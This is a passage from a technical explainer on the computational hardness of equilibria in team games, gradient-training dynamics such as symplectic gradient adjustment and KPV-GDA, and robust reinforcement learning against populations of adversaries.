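When a gate outputs 1, it switches on a payoff term that contains the variational inequality. This term pushes $x$ and $y$ apart at the output node unless one of the team's lists already solves the inequality. An equilibrium without such a solution must therefore have the correct distances throughout the circuit, which gives a solution to the circuit problem. However, the gates that read a node also pull its $x$ and $y$ together, with a strength that isn't known in advance. The construction therefore makes $n^{16}$ versions of each list and adds a different counterweight to each, so that some of the counterweights nearly cancel the pull whatever its strength.

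Some payoff terms now multiply the choices of three maximising players, which is too many for a team of two. The next step breaks each triple product into cubes:

$$6abc = (a+b+c)^3 - (a+b)^3 - (a+c)^3 - (b+c)^3 + a^3 + b^3 + c^3$$

It then replaces each cube with a choice among straight lines. Between 0 and 1, the curve $t^3$ lies above all its tangents, so the highest tangent at a given $t$ is one that touches the curve nearby. At $t = 0.5$, for example, the tangents drawn at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 have heights 0.112, 0.125 and 0.108. An extra maximising player who picks the highest tangent reproduces the slope of the cube, and only the slope matters for equilibrium. For cubes with a minus sign, the extra player minimises instead. Each term now multiplies at most two players' choices.

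Finally, the proof merges the many players on each side into two, whose actions include all the original players' actions. Products between former teammates become products between these two players, and another copying game keeps the two consistent. A player might put all its probability on the actions of one original player. To prevent this, an opponent guesses which original player's actions it will use and wins if the guess is right. The player therefore has to spread its probability almost evenly among the original players' action sets, as in matching pennies. An approximate equilibrium of this four-player game then translates back into an approximate equilibrium of the larger game.

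### Quadratic min-max problems

The intermediate step with only pairwise products also implies that finding an approximate stationary point of a min-max problem is PPAD-complete, even if the objective is a quadratic polynomial and the precision is inverse-polynomial. At such a point, neither side can improve noticeably by following its gradient within the allowed range, so gradient descent-ascent would stay there. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and two colleagues independently proved hardness for quadratic objectives at about the same time.

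Minimising a single function is much easier, because gradient descent finds a nearly stationary point of a smooth function in a number of steps polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$. With an opponent, no algorithm can guarantee this for every quadratic objective unless P = PPAD. Hollender and colleagues had already shown that non-convexity on one side causes some difficulty. A high-precision solution is CLS-hard to find even when the objective is concave for the maximising side and linear in each variable with the others held fixed.

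For more general objectives, another limit holds even if P equals PPAD. According to Anagnostides and colleagues, Bernasconi and colleagues proved in 2026 that an algorithm can need exponentially many queries to find a stationary point if it learns about the objective only by querying it at chosen points. This setting is closer to neural network training, where developers evaluate losses and gradients without analysing the formula behind them.

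### What hardness leaves open

These worst-case results rule out a fast method that works for every team game, but a particular game may still be easy. The games in the proof are also very different from practical training problems. If the variational inequality has ten coordinates, the construction makes $10^{16}$ versions of each list, and the proof for the version with triple products requires an error below $10^{-39}$. The exact powers aren't important, because padding a game with duplicate actions makes it larger without changing the allowed error, but they show how elaborate a construction it takes to encode a hard problem in a team game.

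Even when an equilibrium is hard to compute, training can produce a useful network without reaching one. Farnia and Ozdaglar's GANs, for example, produced good images while far from equilibrium. Linear programming can solve two-player zero-sum games efficiently when the strategies can be listed, but ordinary GANs have far too many strategies for this.

Hardness can also change with the target. A single defender who has to withstand coordinated attackers doesn't need a Nash equilibrium. If the payoff table lists every joint attack, a linear program finds the strategy that minimises the defender's worst-case loss. In the version of the guard game where target A is worth 4, with $g$ again the probability of protecting A, the program is

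$$\text{minimise } v \quad \text{subject to} \quad v \ge 4(1-g), \quad v \ge g, \quad 0 \le g \le 1$$

and the solution is $g = 0.8$. So the guard's safest strategy is easy to compute, although finding an equilibrium of games with the same team sizes is CLS-complete. The position is reversed for a team that commits first without a shared signal. Its best guarantee is a team-maxmin strategy, and finding one is NP-hard even approximately.

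Given the worst-case results, a theorem that some training method quickly finds a near-equilibrium in team games has to assume something about the games, such as independent adversaries, or allow a larger error than the hardness proof covers.

### Constant precision and the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In practice, a fixed error, such as 1% of the largest payoff, might be good enough however large the game is. No one knows whether allowing this error makes equilibria easier to compute in games between two teams. Anagnostides and colleagues list this as an open question for teams of fixed size.

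In two-player general-sum games with $N$ actions per player, an algorithm can find an equilibrium with constant error in quasi-polynomial time, roughly $N^{\log N}$ steps. For 1,000 actions that is about $10^{30}$ steps, far more than a practical polynomial-time algorithm would take but far fewer than the roughly $10^{301}$ steps of an algorithm that takes $2^N$. Rubinstein proved in 2016 that, if a certain assumption holds, no algorithm can do much better for some constant error.

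The assumption is related to the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for $n$ variables that satisfy a list of conditions on three variables each. ETH states that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows as $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$. Rubinstein instead assumed "ETH for PPAD", which states that finding another endpoint in a network described by circuits of size $n$ takes time $2^{\tilde\Omega(n)}$. The tilde means the exponent may be smaller than $n$ by a factor that is a power of $\log n$.

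*Settling the Complexity of Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2017) explains why ordinary ETH wasn't enough. For several other problems, a standard method turns a 3-SAT problem of size $n$ into a problem of size about $2^{\sqrt n}$, which gives a quasi-polynomial bound under ETH. That method relies on the PCP theorem, a result about checking proofs by reading only a few of their symbols, and PPAD has no known equivalent.

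In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) by finding faster algorithms for 3-SAT. The algorithm in Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also counts the solutions. The paper's abstract gives the running time only as $2^{o(n)}$, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than $n$. Aaronson (2026), in *Podcasts about the Topic: Part II*, puts the running time of OpenAI's algorithm at roughly $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$.

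The new algorithms apply to PPAD too. Circuits can check whether a point in the network is an endpoint, and a standard translation turns circuits of size $n$ into a 3-SAT problem whose number of variables is proportional to $n$. A faster 3-SAT algorithm therefore finds endpoints faster. This refutes the stricter version of ETH for PPAD, the one with $2^{cn}$.

An algorithm with the running time that Aaronson gives would not contradict Rubinstein's version, because the tilde already allows for a factor of $\sqrt{\log n}$. Rubinstein's proof turns circuits of size $n$ into a game with about $N = 2^{\sqrt n}$ actions, so $n$ is about $(\log N)^2$ and a running time near $2^n$ becomes roughly $N^{\log N}$. Dividing the exponent by $\sqrt{\log n}$ changes this too little to affect his bound.

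But the assumption has become less secure. A 3-SAT algorithm that took time $2^{n^{0.99}}$ would refute it, and now that 3-SAT has turned out not to need nearly exhaustive search, it is harder to argue that PPAD does. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, points out that lower bounds that assume ETH itself have lost their premise. He also calculates that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, so it is no faster on any input that fits in a computer.

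The results for teams assume only that P differs from CLS or PPAD, so they don't depend on either version of ETH. An algorithm that takes time $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$ is still far slower than polynomial time.

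## Whether gradient training settles down

Developers of adversarial systems rarely compute an equilibrium. They train each network on its own gradient and stop when the results look good. In a two-player zero-sum game, this often makes the players circle the equilibrium, but small changes to the method can correct that. The problem is harder with teammates, because they can push each other away from the equilibrium.

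### Descent and rotation

Suppose $n$ players each choose weights $w_i$ to minimise a loss $\ell_i$, which may depend on everyone's weights. Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018), in *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, collect the players' gradients into one list, the simultaneous gradient:

$$\xi(w) = (\nabla_{w_1}\ell_1, \dots, \nabla_{w_n}\ell_n)$$

In each round, all the players take a small step along $-\xi$. With one player this is ordinary gradient descent, which lowers a single function. With several players, each part of $\xi$ comes from a different loss, so there may be no function that every step lowers.

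The Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\xi$. Its block in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the effect of player $j$'s moves on player $i$'s gradient. Like any square matrix, it splits into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part:

$$J = S + A, \qquad S = \tfrac12(J + J^\top), \qquad A = \tfrac12(J - J^\top)$$

If $A$ is zero everywhere, the players are in effect descending a single function, as if they shared a loss. If $S$ is zero everywhere, they move in orbits, and infinitesimal steps leave the length of $\xi$ unchanged, much as a planet's total energy stays constant. Balduzzi and colleagues call games of this second kind Hamiltonian, after the equations of classical mechanics. In most games, neither $A$ nor $S$ is zero everywhere.

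The eigenvalues of $J$ at an equilibrium predict how training behaves nearby. With step size $\eta$, each round multiplies a deviation along an eigenvector by $1 - \eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. The deviation shrinks for small enough $\eta$ if $\lambda$ has a positive real part, and grows for any $\eta$ if the real part is negative. If $\lambda$ is purely imaginary, the players circle the equilibrium and drift slowly outwards, because each step is straight and ends slightly outside the curve they were following.

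### Three players in a circle

Gradient training can move away from an equilibrium even with two players, for example when one controls $x$ and has loss $xy$ while the other controls $y$ and has loss $-xy$. The eigenvalues of the gradient dynamics are $\pm i$, so each simultaneous update with step size 0.1 multiplies the distance from the equilibrium at zero by $\sqrt{1.01}$. After 100 steps, the distance has grown by a factor of about 1.6.

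Now let three players choose $x$, $y$ and $z$, with losses $x(y-z)$, $y(z-x)$ and $z(x-y)$. Each pair is playing a copy of the two-player game, and the three losses add up to zero. The simultaneous gradient is $(y-z,\; z-x,\; x-y)$, and

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix is antisymmetric, with eigenvalues 0 and $\pm i\sqrt3$, so the players only rotate. Each step of size 0.1 now multiplies the distance from equilibrium by $\sqrt{1.03}$, so it grows about 4.4-fold in 100 steps.

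The zero eigenvalue corresponds to a line of equilibria, since whenever $x = y = z$ no player can gain by moving. Training never changes the sum $x+y+z$, so players who start at (1, 0, 0) circle the point (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). This fits Bailey's result for games with an odd number of coordinates.

Whether a third player makes rotation worse depends on how the losses are combined. Each player here takes part in two games and adds the losses. If the players averaged them instead, the rotation would be half as fast, and the distance would grow only about 1.5-fold, less than with two players. Smaller steps also help: when the losses are added, taking ten times as many steps, each a tenth of the size, limits the growth to about 16%. But no fixed step size, however small, makes the players converge.

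### Symplectic gradient adjustment

Balduzzi and colleagues correct the rotation by adding a term to the gradient, a method they call symplectic gradient adjustment (SGA), after the geometry used in classical mechanics:

$$\xi_\lambda = \xi + \lambda A^\top \xi$$

Here $\lambda$ is a weight the developer chooses. The added term is always at right angles to $\xi$, so it bends the path without reversing it. In a game with no rotation, $A$ is zero and the method is ordinary gradient descent.

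At (1, 0, 0) in the three-player game, $\xi$ is $(0, -1, 1)$, which points around the line of equilibria, and $A^\top\xi$ is $(2, -1, -1)$, which points directly away from it. Since the players move against the gradient, the added term moves them towards the line. With $\lambda = 1$ and a step of 0.1, about 4% of their initial distance from the line remains after ten steps.

Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *Differentiable Game Mechanics*, prove that SGA converges from any starting point close enough to a stable fixed point, if the step is small and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and $4/\kappa$. Here $\kappa$ is the difference between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of $S$. A fixed point is stable if $S$ has no negative eigenvalues there and $J$ is invertible. In the three-player game $J$ has a zero eigenvalue, so the theorem doesn't cover it even though SGA works.

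The adjustment also allows larger steps. Balduzzi and colleagues tested losses of $\tfrac12x^2 + 10xy$ and $\tfrac12y^2 - 10xy$, which combine a weak pull towards the equilibrium with a strong rotation. Plain gradient training would converge with any step below 2 if there were no rotation, but with the rotation it needs a step below about 0.02. At a step of 0.032, plain training diverged while SGA converged, and SGA only began to overshoot at 0.1.

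SGA can pull players towards a point that each would do better to leave. This can happen when $\lambda$ is positive, the rotation is strong and both players' losses curve slightly downwards at that point. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore choose the sign of $\lambda$ according to whether the nearby point seems to attract or repel. They also accept that the adjustment may raise a player's own loss, because they want a stable result rather than the best one for each player.

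Computing the adjustment takes about two extra passes of backpropagation, which is practical, but the published GAN tests are small. On data grouped in 16 clusters, an ordinary GAN covered only some clusters and later hopped between them, while training with SGA produced the correct distribution. Letcher and colleagues added a test on a 75-dimensional bell curve. An ordinary GAN learned the correct spread in only one direction, but with SGA, it learned the spread approximately in all of them. Each of these GANs had only two players, a generator and a discriminator.

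### Two teams matching pennies

Kalogiannis and colleagues designed their team version of matching pennies to make the standard training methods fail. Each team has two players, who have to agree on a side of the coin, as in Schulman and Vazirani's version. If only one team agrees, it wins $\omega$, a number between 0 and 1. The only Nash equilibrium is for all four players to choose heads with probability ½.

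Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the amounts by which team A's probabilities of heads exceed ½, and $q_1$ and $q_2$ the same for team B. Team A minimises and team B maximises

$$U = -(p_1+p_2)(q_1+q_2) + 2\omega\,(q_1q_2 - p_1p_2)$$

The first product comes from the contest between the teams and causes rotation. The other products come from interactions between teammates. If one member of team A leans towards heads, its teammate gains by leaning the same way, so each pushes the other further from ½.

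Plain descent-ascent must fail because the eigenvalues of $J$ add up to zero. Their sum equals the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, and every diagonal entry is zero because each player's expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities. For every deviation to shrink, all the eigenvalues would need positive real parts, which would make their sum positive, so either the players only rotate or some deviations grow by themselves.

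A two-player zero-sum game with mixed strategies is always in the rotating case. In the team game, the eigenvalues are $2\omega$ (twice) and $-2\omega \pm 2i$. Differences between teammates shrink, but if teammates move away from ½ together, they spiral outwards. With $\omega = ½$ and a step of 0.1, a joint deviation of 0.001 grows to 0.1 in about 40 steps, and smaller steps slow this growth but don't stop it.

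Kalogiannis and colleagues also tested three methods that can correct rotation in two-player games:

- Optimistic gradient descent-ascent steps along twice the current gradient minus the previous one, as a forecast of the next gradient.
- Extragradient takes a trial step, measures the gradient there, and then applies that gradient from the original point.
- Optimistic multiplicative weights update raises the probability of actions that have earned more, and counts the latest payoffs twice.

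For step sizes below certain limits, all four methods provably converge only from a set of starting points that a random start has zero probability of being in. PPAD-completeness doesn't explain this failure, because it concerns how computation grows with the size of the game, and this game is tiny.

The table shows how one step of size 0.1 changes the distance from equilibrium. For the team game, it shows the change when teammates move together.

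| Method | Two players, $xy$ | Three players | Two teams, $\omega = ½$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain descent-ascent | +0.5% | +1.5% | +11.8% |
| Extragradient | −0.5% | −1.5% | +9.7% |
| SGA, $\lambda = 1$ | −9.4% | −27.9% | −19.4% |

With extragradient, players in the two- and three-player games slowly approach equilibrium instead of slowly drifting away from it. In the team game, extragradient offsets only a little of the push between teammates, and with $\omega = ½$ it would not converge at any step size. The limits on step size matter when $\omega$ is small. With $\omega = 0.1$ and a step of 0.3, which is above the theorem's limit, extragradient moves players near equilibrium about 3% closer to it each step.

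SGA, which Kalogiannis and colleagues did not test, converges to the equilibrium here, even though that equilibrium repels the players and SGA is meant to avoid such points. This is still useful to a developer who wants to reach the game's only equilibrium. But to use SGA, each player needs information about how the others' losses respond to its moves, and independent learners may not have it.

Extragradient can converge even when teammates interact. Suppose the payoff is $q_1q_2 - p_1p_2 + 2(p_1q_1 - p_2q_2)$. Teammates still gain by choosing values with the same sign, but each also plays a separate game against one opponent, and these games cancel that effect. The eigenvalues are $\pm i\sqrt3$, as in the three-player game, so extragradient converges with a small step.

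Kalogiannis and colleagues prove a more general result for plain descent-ascent. At some mixed equilibria, if one player had to commit to a single action, a teammate would have a reason to change strategy. When every action has nonzero probability at such an equilibrium, plain descent-ascent almost never converges to it, regardless of the number of players and actions.

### A GAN with two teams

Kalogiannis and colleagues tested gradient training on a two-cluster example they call Team-WGAN, a Wasserstein GAN with a team on each side. One generator chooses a location $\theta$, and another chooses the probability $p$ of keeping a sample's sign. Plain descent-ascent failed, but optimistic descent-ascent and extragradient both found the data distribution.

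The formula for the game explains the difference. The generators' choices interact through the term $-(2p-1)\,v^\top\theta$, where $v$ holds one discriminator's weights. At the equilibria, the generated data match the real data and the discriminators' weights are all zero, so the interaction between the generators vanishes and only rotation between the teams remains. A team whose members interact during training can therefore behave like a single player near the solution.

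For games where the push remains, Kalogiannis and colleagues borrowed a technique from control engineering, where designers sometimes have to steady a machine without knowing its resting point. In their method, KPV-GDA, each player keeps a slowly moving estimate of where its strategy should settle. Write $z$ for all the players' strategies and $m$ for the estimates. With the simple settings the paper recommends, the updates are

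$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\,\xi(z_t) - \eta c\,(z_t - m_t), \qquad m_{t+1} = m_t + \eta p\,(z_t - m_t)$$

The number $c$ sets how strongly each strategy is drawn back to its estimate, and $p$, which is small, sets how quickly the estimate follows the strategy. Any probability that ends up below 0 or above 1 is moved back to the nearer limit. The players don't need to share anything, because each uses only its own gradient and estimate.

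The pull must be stronger than the push away from equilibrium, but it can also be too strong. The strategy then stays so close to its estimate that the two slowly drift away together. If the repelling eigenvalues are $-a \pm bi$, with $a > 0$, the paper's condition is that $c$ lies between the largest $a$ and the smallest $(a^2+b^2)/a$. In team matching pennies this means

$$2\omega < c < 2\omega + \frac{2}{\omega}$$

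With $\omega = ½$, any $c$ between 1 and 5 works if $\eta$ and $p$ are small enough. Kalogiannis and colleagues used $c = 1.1$ and $p = 0.3$, and the players converged.

The upper limit also implies that the simple method needs some rotation, because if a repelling eigenvalue has no imaginary part, $b$ is zero and no value of $c$ satisfies the condition. A second theorem guarantees that more general settings exist for any equilibrium with an invertible Jacobian. But Kalogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem is of little practical use, because finding those settings could require knowing the equilibrium in advance.

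They also ran the method on 500 random games between two teams of two, in which each player had two actions. With the same settings in every game, it reached equilibrium in almost all of them. It also reached equilibrium in most random games with three actions per player, for which they chose slightly different settings. They didn't run plain descent-ascent on the same games, so these tests don't show how much of the success is due to the feedback. Some of the games may also have had pure equilibria, which can be easier to reach.

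### Averages and last iterates

The average of the players' strategies can converge even when the strategies themselves don't. In matching pennies, for instance, each player's probability of choosing heads can keep circling ½ while its average stays close to ½. Last-iterate convergence is a stronger property, which requires the current strategies to approach an equilibrium. It matters for neural networks because developers usually deploy the latest network, and averaging the weights of several networks doesn't produce their average behaviour.

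In games between teams, even the average strategy may not reach a Nash equilibrium. Kalogiannis and colleagues changed their game by doubling the stakes when team A agreed on heads and team B also agreed. The average strategies of all four standard methods then settled at points that were not Nash equilibria. This is consistent with no-regret learning theory, which guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium in such games.

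Zero-sum polymatrix games are more favourable because the players' average strategies do approach a Nash equilibrium. Cai and colleagues' 2025 paper on last-iterate convergence shows how players can use these averages as their actual strategies. Each player privately runs an ordinary learning rule and plays the average of all the strategies it has produced so far. But the rule needs to know what each action would have earned if everyone had played their latest private strategies, and they played the averages instead.

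Because payoffs are sums of two-player games, each player can work this out. In round $t$, everyone plays an average of $t$ strategies, so the observed payoff of an action, $\bar u_t$, is the average of $t$ payoffs. The missing one is

$$u_t = t\,\bar u_t - \sum_{k<t} u_k$$

For example, if an action earned 1 in the first round and 0.4 in the second, it would have earned $2 \times 0.4 - 1 = -0.2$ against the others' new private strategies. The players don't need to communicate, but they all have to follow the procedure.

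With optimistic multiplicative weights as the private rule, no player can gain more than

$$\frac{\sum_i \log d_i}{\eta T}$$

by deviating after $T$ rounds, where $d_i$ is player $i$'s number of actions, payoffs lie in a range of 1, and the step $\eta$ is at most $1/(2(n-1))$. For three players with two actions each, the bound after 1,000 rounds is 0.008. For ten players it is 0.12, so additional players slow convergence but don't prevent it.

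That result assumes players can see what every action would have earned. If they see only the payoff of the action they took, the error shrinks as $T^{-1/5}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so cutting it to a tenth takes roughly 100,000 times as many rounds. Cai and colleagues note that the method doesn't extend to games whose payoffs are curved instead of linear, so it can't be applied directly to network weights.

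If $x$, $y$ and $z$ were limited, the three-player game would be a zero-sum polymatrix game, so the players' average strategies would approach an equilibrium. The payoffs in team matching pennies are also sums of interactions between pairs, so players could use the same procedure there. But because teammates share gains, the two-player games don't add up to zero, and the average the players reach needn't be an equilibrium.

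### Settling in the wrong place

In a two-player zero-sum game, gradient training with small steps converges to a Nash equilibrium if it starts nearby and each player's loss curves upwards there in that player's own parameters. *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (Mazumdar, Ratliff and Sastry, 2018) proves this and shows that it can fail in other games. Suppose two teammates, one choosing $x$ and the other $y$, share the loss $\tfrac12x^2 + 2xy + \tfrac12y^2$. At $x = y = 0$, neither can lower the loss alone, but moving together to $x = 1$ and $y = -1$ lowers it from 0 to −1. Gradient descent moves away from the equilibrium in that direction, which is good for a team with no opponent.

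Training can also converge to a point that is not an equilibrium, even with two players and opposite payoffs. Let one player choose $x$ to minimise

$$f(x,y) = x^2 + 2xy + \tfrac12y^2$$

while the other chooses $y$ to maximise it. Small gradient steps bring both players to zero. But with $x$ at zero, any change in $y$ would raise $f$, so the maximising player has settled at its worst possible choice. An adversary that has stopped changing during training may therefore still have a much stronger attack available.

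In the game with two attackers and a guard, gradient training reaches an equilibrium, but it is the kind that leaves the guard most exposed. The attackers' choices reinforce each other, so all three players spiral away from choosing at random until they settle on the same target.

### Chaos with many players

Circling is at least predictable. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting point lead to completely different paths. Mazumdar and colleagues point out that the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos that began as a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere, is also gradient training in a game with three players. Suitable losses are

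$$\ell_1 = \sigma\left(\tfrac12x^2 - xy\right), \qquad \ell_2 = \tfrac12y^2 - xy\,(r - z), \qquad \ell_3 = \tfrac12bz^2 - xyz$$

With the usual constants ($\sigma = 10$, $r = 28$ and $b = 8/3$), the players never settle or repeat their path, but they stay within a bounded region.

The same construction turns any smooth system of equations into a game. Each player controls one variable and has a loss whose slope produces the required motion. General theory therefore can't rule out any kind of behaviour in general-sum games. If each player controls one number and takes infinitesimal steps, chaos requires at least three players, because with two the smooth paths lie in a plane, where they can't cross and so can't become tangled enough. This limit doesn't apply to two networks with many weights each, because their paths aren't confined to a plane.

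A game built to reproduce a chaotic system is little evidence of how common chaos is. In 2018, Sanders, Farmer and Galla tested this more broadly by generating random payoffs for games with many actions and letting the players learn from experience. The range of conditions under which learning reached a stable point shrank as they added players, and vanished as the number of players approached infinity. But designers don't choose payoffs at random. In zero-sum polymatrix games, Cai and colleagues' method converges with any number of players, so the structure of the payoffs can matter more than the number of players.

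### From small games to large networks

The zero-trace argument doesn't carry over directly to neural networks, because a network's loss is usually curved in its own weights, and that curvature can pull training toward the equilibrium or push it away. Developers can also add curvature with a penalty. In the small games, adding $\tfrac12\mu$ times the squared distance from the equilibrium to each player's loss adds $\mu$ to every eigenvalue. With a step of 0.1, plain descent-ascent converges in the two-player game if $\mu$ is above about 0.05, and in the three-player game if it is above about 0.15. In team matching pennies with $\omega = ½$, convergence requires $\mu$ above 1.2.

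With smaller steps, the rotating games need hardly any penalty, but the team game always needs a $\mu$ above 1. In practice nobody knows where the equilibrium is, so a penalty usually changes where training settles. The details of the penalty can also matter a lot, as in the diverging runs of Huang and colleagues' GAN.

Separable groups avoid the push between teammates. If a generator trains on the average score of several discriminators, changing one discriminator has no effect on another's gradient, so the blocks of $J$ that connect them are zero. The same holds for the eight discriminators in HiFi-GAN, whose losses the generator adds together. DuelGAN's discriminators affect each other directly, and DuelGAN got better results when that interaction was reduced to almost nothing by the end of training. This fits the theory, although the paper didn't measure the eigenvalues.

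Kalogiannis and colleagues' network experiments support using several generators, but they don't test whether the new method, KPV-GDA, makes large networks converge. On data in eight clusters, eight small generators with eight small discriminators learned the distribution, while a single large GAN missed or merged clusters. For CIFAR-10, they show sample images from MGAN after 300 iterations and from a single-generator Wasserstein GAN after 10,000 to 25,000. MGAN's images look more varied early on, but they report no scores, and neither network was trained with KPV-GDA.

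Convergence matters more for a defender that developers will freeze and deploy than for an image generator, which can work well far from equilibrium. If training is still cycling, the defender's weaknesses depend on when developers stop it, and the latest version may be vulnerable to an attack that an earlier one resisted.

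## Training against a fixed number of adversaries

A defender that trains against one adversary may learn to resist only that adversary, so an obvious remedy is to use several. Whether this works depends on what "robust" means. Three claims are easy to run together:

- The learner does well against the adversaries it trained with.
- It does well against new adversaries of the same kind, with the same powers.
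- It copes with changes that no adversary in training could have produced, such as more slippery feet when the adversaries could only interfere with the motors.

The reward at the end of training measures the learner's performance only against the training adversaries, and a high reward may just mean that they were weak. If the learner has reached an equilibrium strategy, two-player zero-sum theory gives a guarantee about its performance against new adversaries of the same kind. The theory gives no guarantee about other changes, although robots are often trained this way to prepare them for such changes.

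### Wind from the north or south

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how training against a single adversary can do harm. A robot learns to walk east while an adversary supplies wind from the north or the south. If the wind in a given situation always comes from the north, the robot learns to push north. It keeps doing so when the wind stops, and may fall over.

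In a toy version of the problem, the wind is $w = 1$ or $w = -1$, the robot leans into it by $\ell$, and the robot's loss is $(w-\ell)^2$. A robot trained only on $w = 1$ learns to lean by 1, which gives it zero loss in that wind. Its loss rises to 1 if the wind drops to $w = 0$ and to 4 if the wind reverses. An upright robot has a loss of 1 in either wind, which is the lowest possible worst-case loss, but training keeps it upright only if it keeps encountering both winds. With one deterministic adversary, the robot learns to lean into the current wind, the adversary reverses the wind, and the cycle repeats, as in matching pennies.

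Making the adversary's actions random doesn't help much, because control policies usually draw new Gaussian noise at each time step. If the noise is small, the wind remains predictable, and if it is large, the gusts cancel out over time. Neither prepares the robot for a strong, steady wind from an unknown direction. Training for that requires choosing the wind's direction at random and then keeping it fixed.

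### How RAP works

Vinitsky and colleagues' method, Robustness via Adversary Populations (RAP), does this by drawing one of $n$ adversaries for each episode. The objective is

$$\max_\theta \min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,\; a_t + \alpha\,\bar a_t^{\,i})\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the robot's weights and $\phi_i$ for those of adversary $i$. In state $s_t$ the robot chooses action $a_t$, the adversary adds its action $\bar a_t^{\,i}$ scaled by a strength $\alpha$, and the robot earns reward $r$. The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. In the experiments, the robot's control signals ranged from −1 to 1, and an adversary could shift each by up to 0.25.

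Training repeats three steps:

1. For each episode, draw an adversary with equal probability and run it with the robot until the episode ends.
2. Update the robot on all the episodes, using a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.
3. Update each adversary on its own episodes only, with the negative of the robot's reward.

The adversaries form a separable group and, like several generators facing one discriminator, gain nothing by differing from one another. Vinitsky and colleagues rely on random initial weights and noisy gradients to keep the adversaries different. The researchers also expect that when the robot overfits to one adversary, it will become vulnerable to another.

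### Swapping adversaries between training runs

Vinitsky and colleagues tested how well robots resisted new adversaries by pairing each robot with adversaries from other training runs, which differed only in their random seeds. Robots trained against one adversary earned high rewards against their own and very low ones against any other. Robots trained against three adversaries generally performed as well against the new adversaries as against their own.

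The contrast is striking, but the test is fairly lenient. The swapped adversaries had learned to attack a different robot, and an adversary trained from scratch against the frozen robot might find more weaknesses. For populations, each result also averages over the three adversaries from a run, which could hide a single successful adversary. The adversaries in a population may also be weaker, since each trains on a third of the episodes. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge this last possibility and address it with tests that change the physics instead of swapping adversaries.

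### Changes in friction

These tests used three simulated robots: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Half-Cheetah and the four-legged Ant. Each robot faced eight combinations of high and low friction on different parts of its body or the floor, most of which the adversaries probably could not have imitated. The comparison included domain randomisation, which trains a robot in simulators whose friction and mass vary at random within ranges that the designer chooses. The table gives average rewards over ten training runs:

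| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Training against a population of adversaries helped the Hopper a great deal. The Half-Cheetah gained about 15% with five adversaries and almost nothing with one. The Ant gained 10% with one adversary and little more with three.

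On the Hopper, three adversaries and domain randomisation have nearly the same average reward, but the average is misleading. Three adversaries raised the reward from a little over 400 to between 2,080 and 2,240 on five of the eight tests, but only from about 550 to about 600 on the other three. Domain randomisation scored between 1,560 and 1,710 on all eight, so it would be much better for a robot that has to work under any of these conditions.

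Domain randomisation had the advantage of training on varied friction, but it can also go wrong. The Half-Cheetah learned to do well on slippery surfaces but less well on others, and performed worse than it did with no randomisation. When Vinitsky and colleagues chose a different range of friction, domain randomisation became the most robust method for this robot. Training with adversaries removes the need to choose such a range, but someone still has to choose how strong the adversaries are and how they can interfere.

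Training against a single adversary can even make performance worse. In separate tests that changed the Hopper's mass and overall friction, its average reward was 1,182 when trained without an adversary, 1,094 with one and 2,039 with three. Pinto and colleagues had found that one adversary helped. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Pinto's team chose by hand where the adversary could attack, such as at particular leg joints.

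### Why more adversaries can be worse

Vinitsky and colleagues trained the Hopper robot against up to eleven adversaries. Its average test reward rose as the number of adversaries increased to three, then roughly declined. They fixed the total training at 700 rounds of 100,000 simulation steps, so a single adversary trained on 70 million steps, each of three on about 23 million, and each of eleven on about 6 million. With more adversaries, each adversary's updates also used fewer steps and were therefore noisier. The robot would spend much of its time beating poorly trained opponents, and could learn to exploit their mistakes.

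This explanation is plausible, but they didn't confirm it by giving every adversary a full training budget. Drawing adversaries uniformly may also hurt performance. If only one of eleven is dangerous, the robot meets it in 9% of episodes and may do best on average by losing those. Drawing the dangerous one more often might fix that, but training the adversaries for longer wouldn't. Three adversaries isn't always the best number either. The Half-Cheetah did better with five, and the Hopper's results with three and five differ by much less than the spread within individual tests.

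In *DiffFP*, Karthikeyan and Pant (2025) also warn that training a population on a limited budget can leave it full of under-trained policies. They instead train a single policy that can represent several distinct behaviours, using the same kind of diffusion model that generates images. In simulated racing and pursuit games, this policy was more robust to unfamiliar opponents than policies trained with standard reinforcement learning. But both the learner and its opponent used the new kind of policy, so the result doesn't show what a more flexible opponent contributes by itself.

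### Three possible explanations

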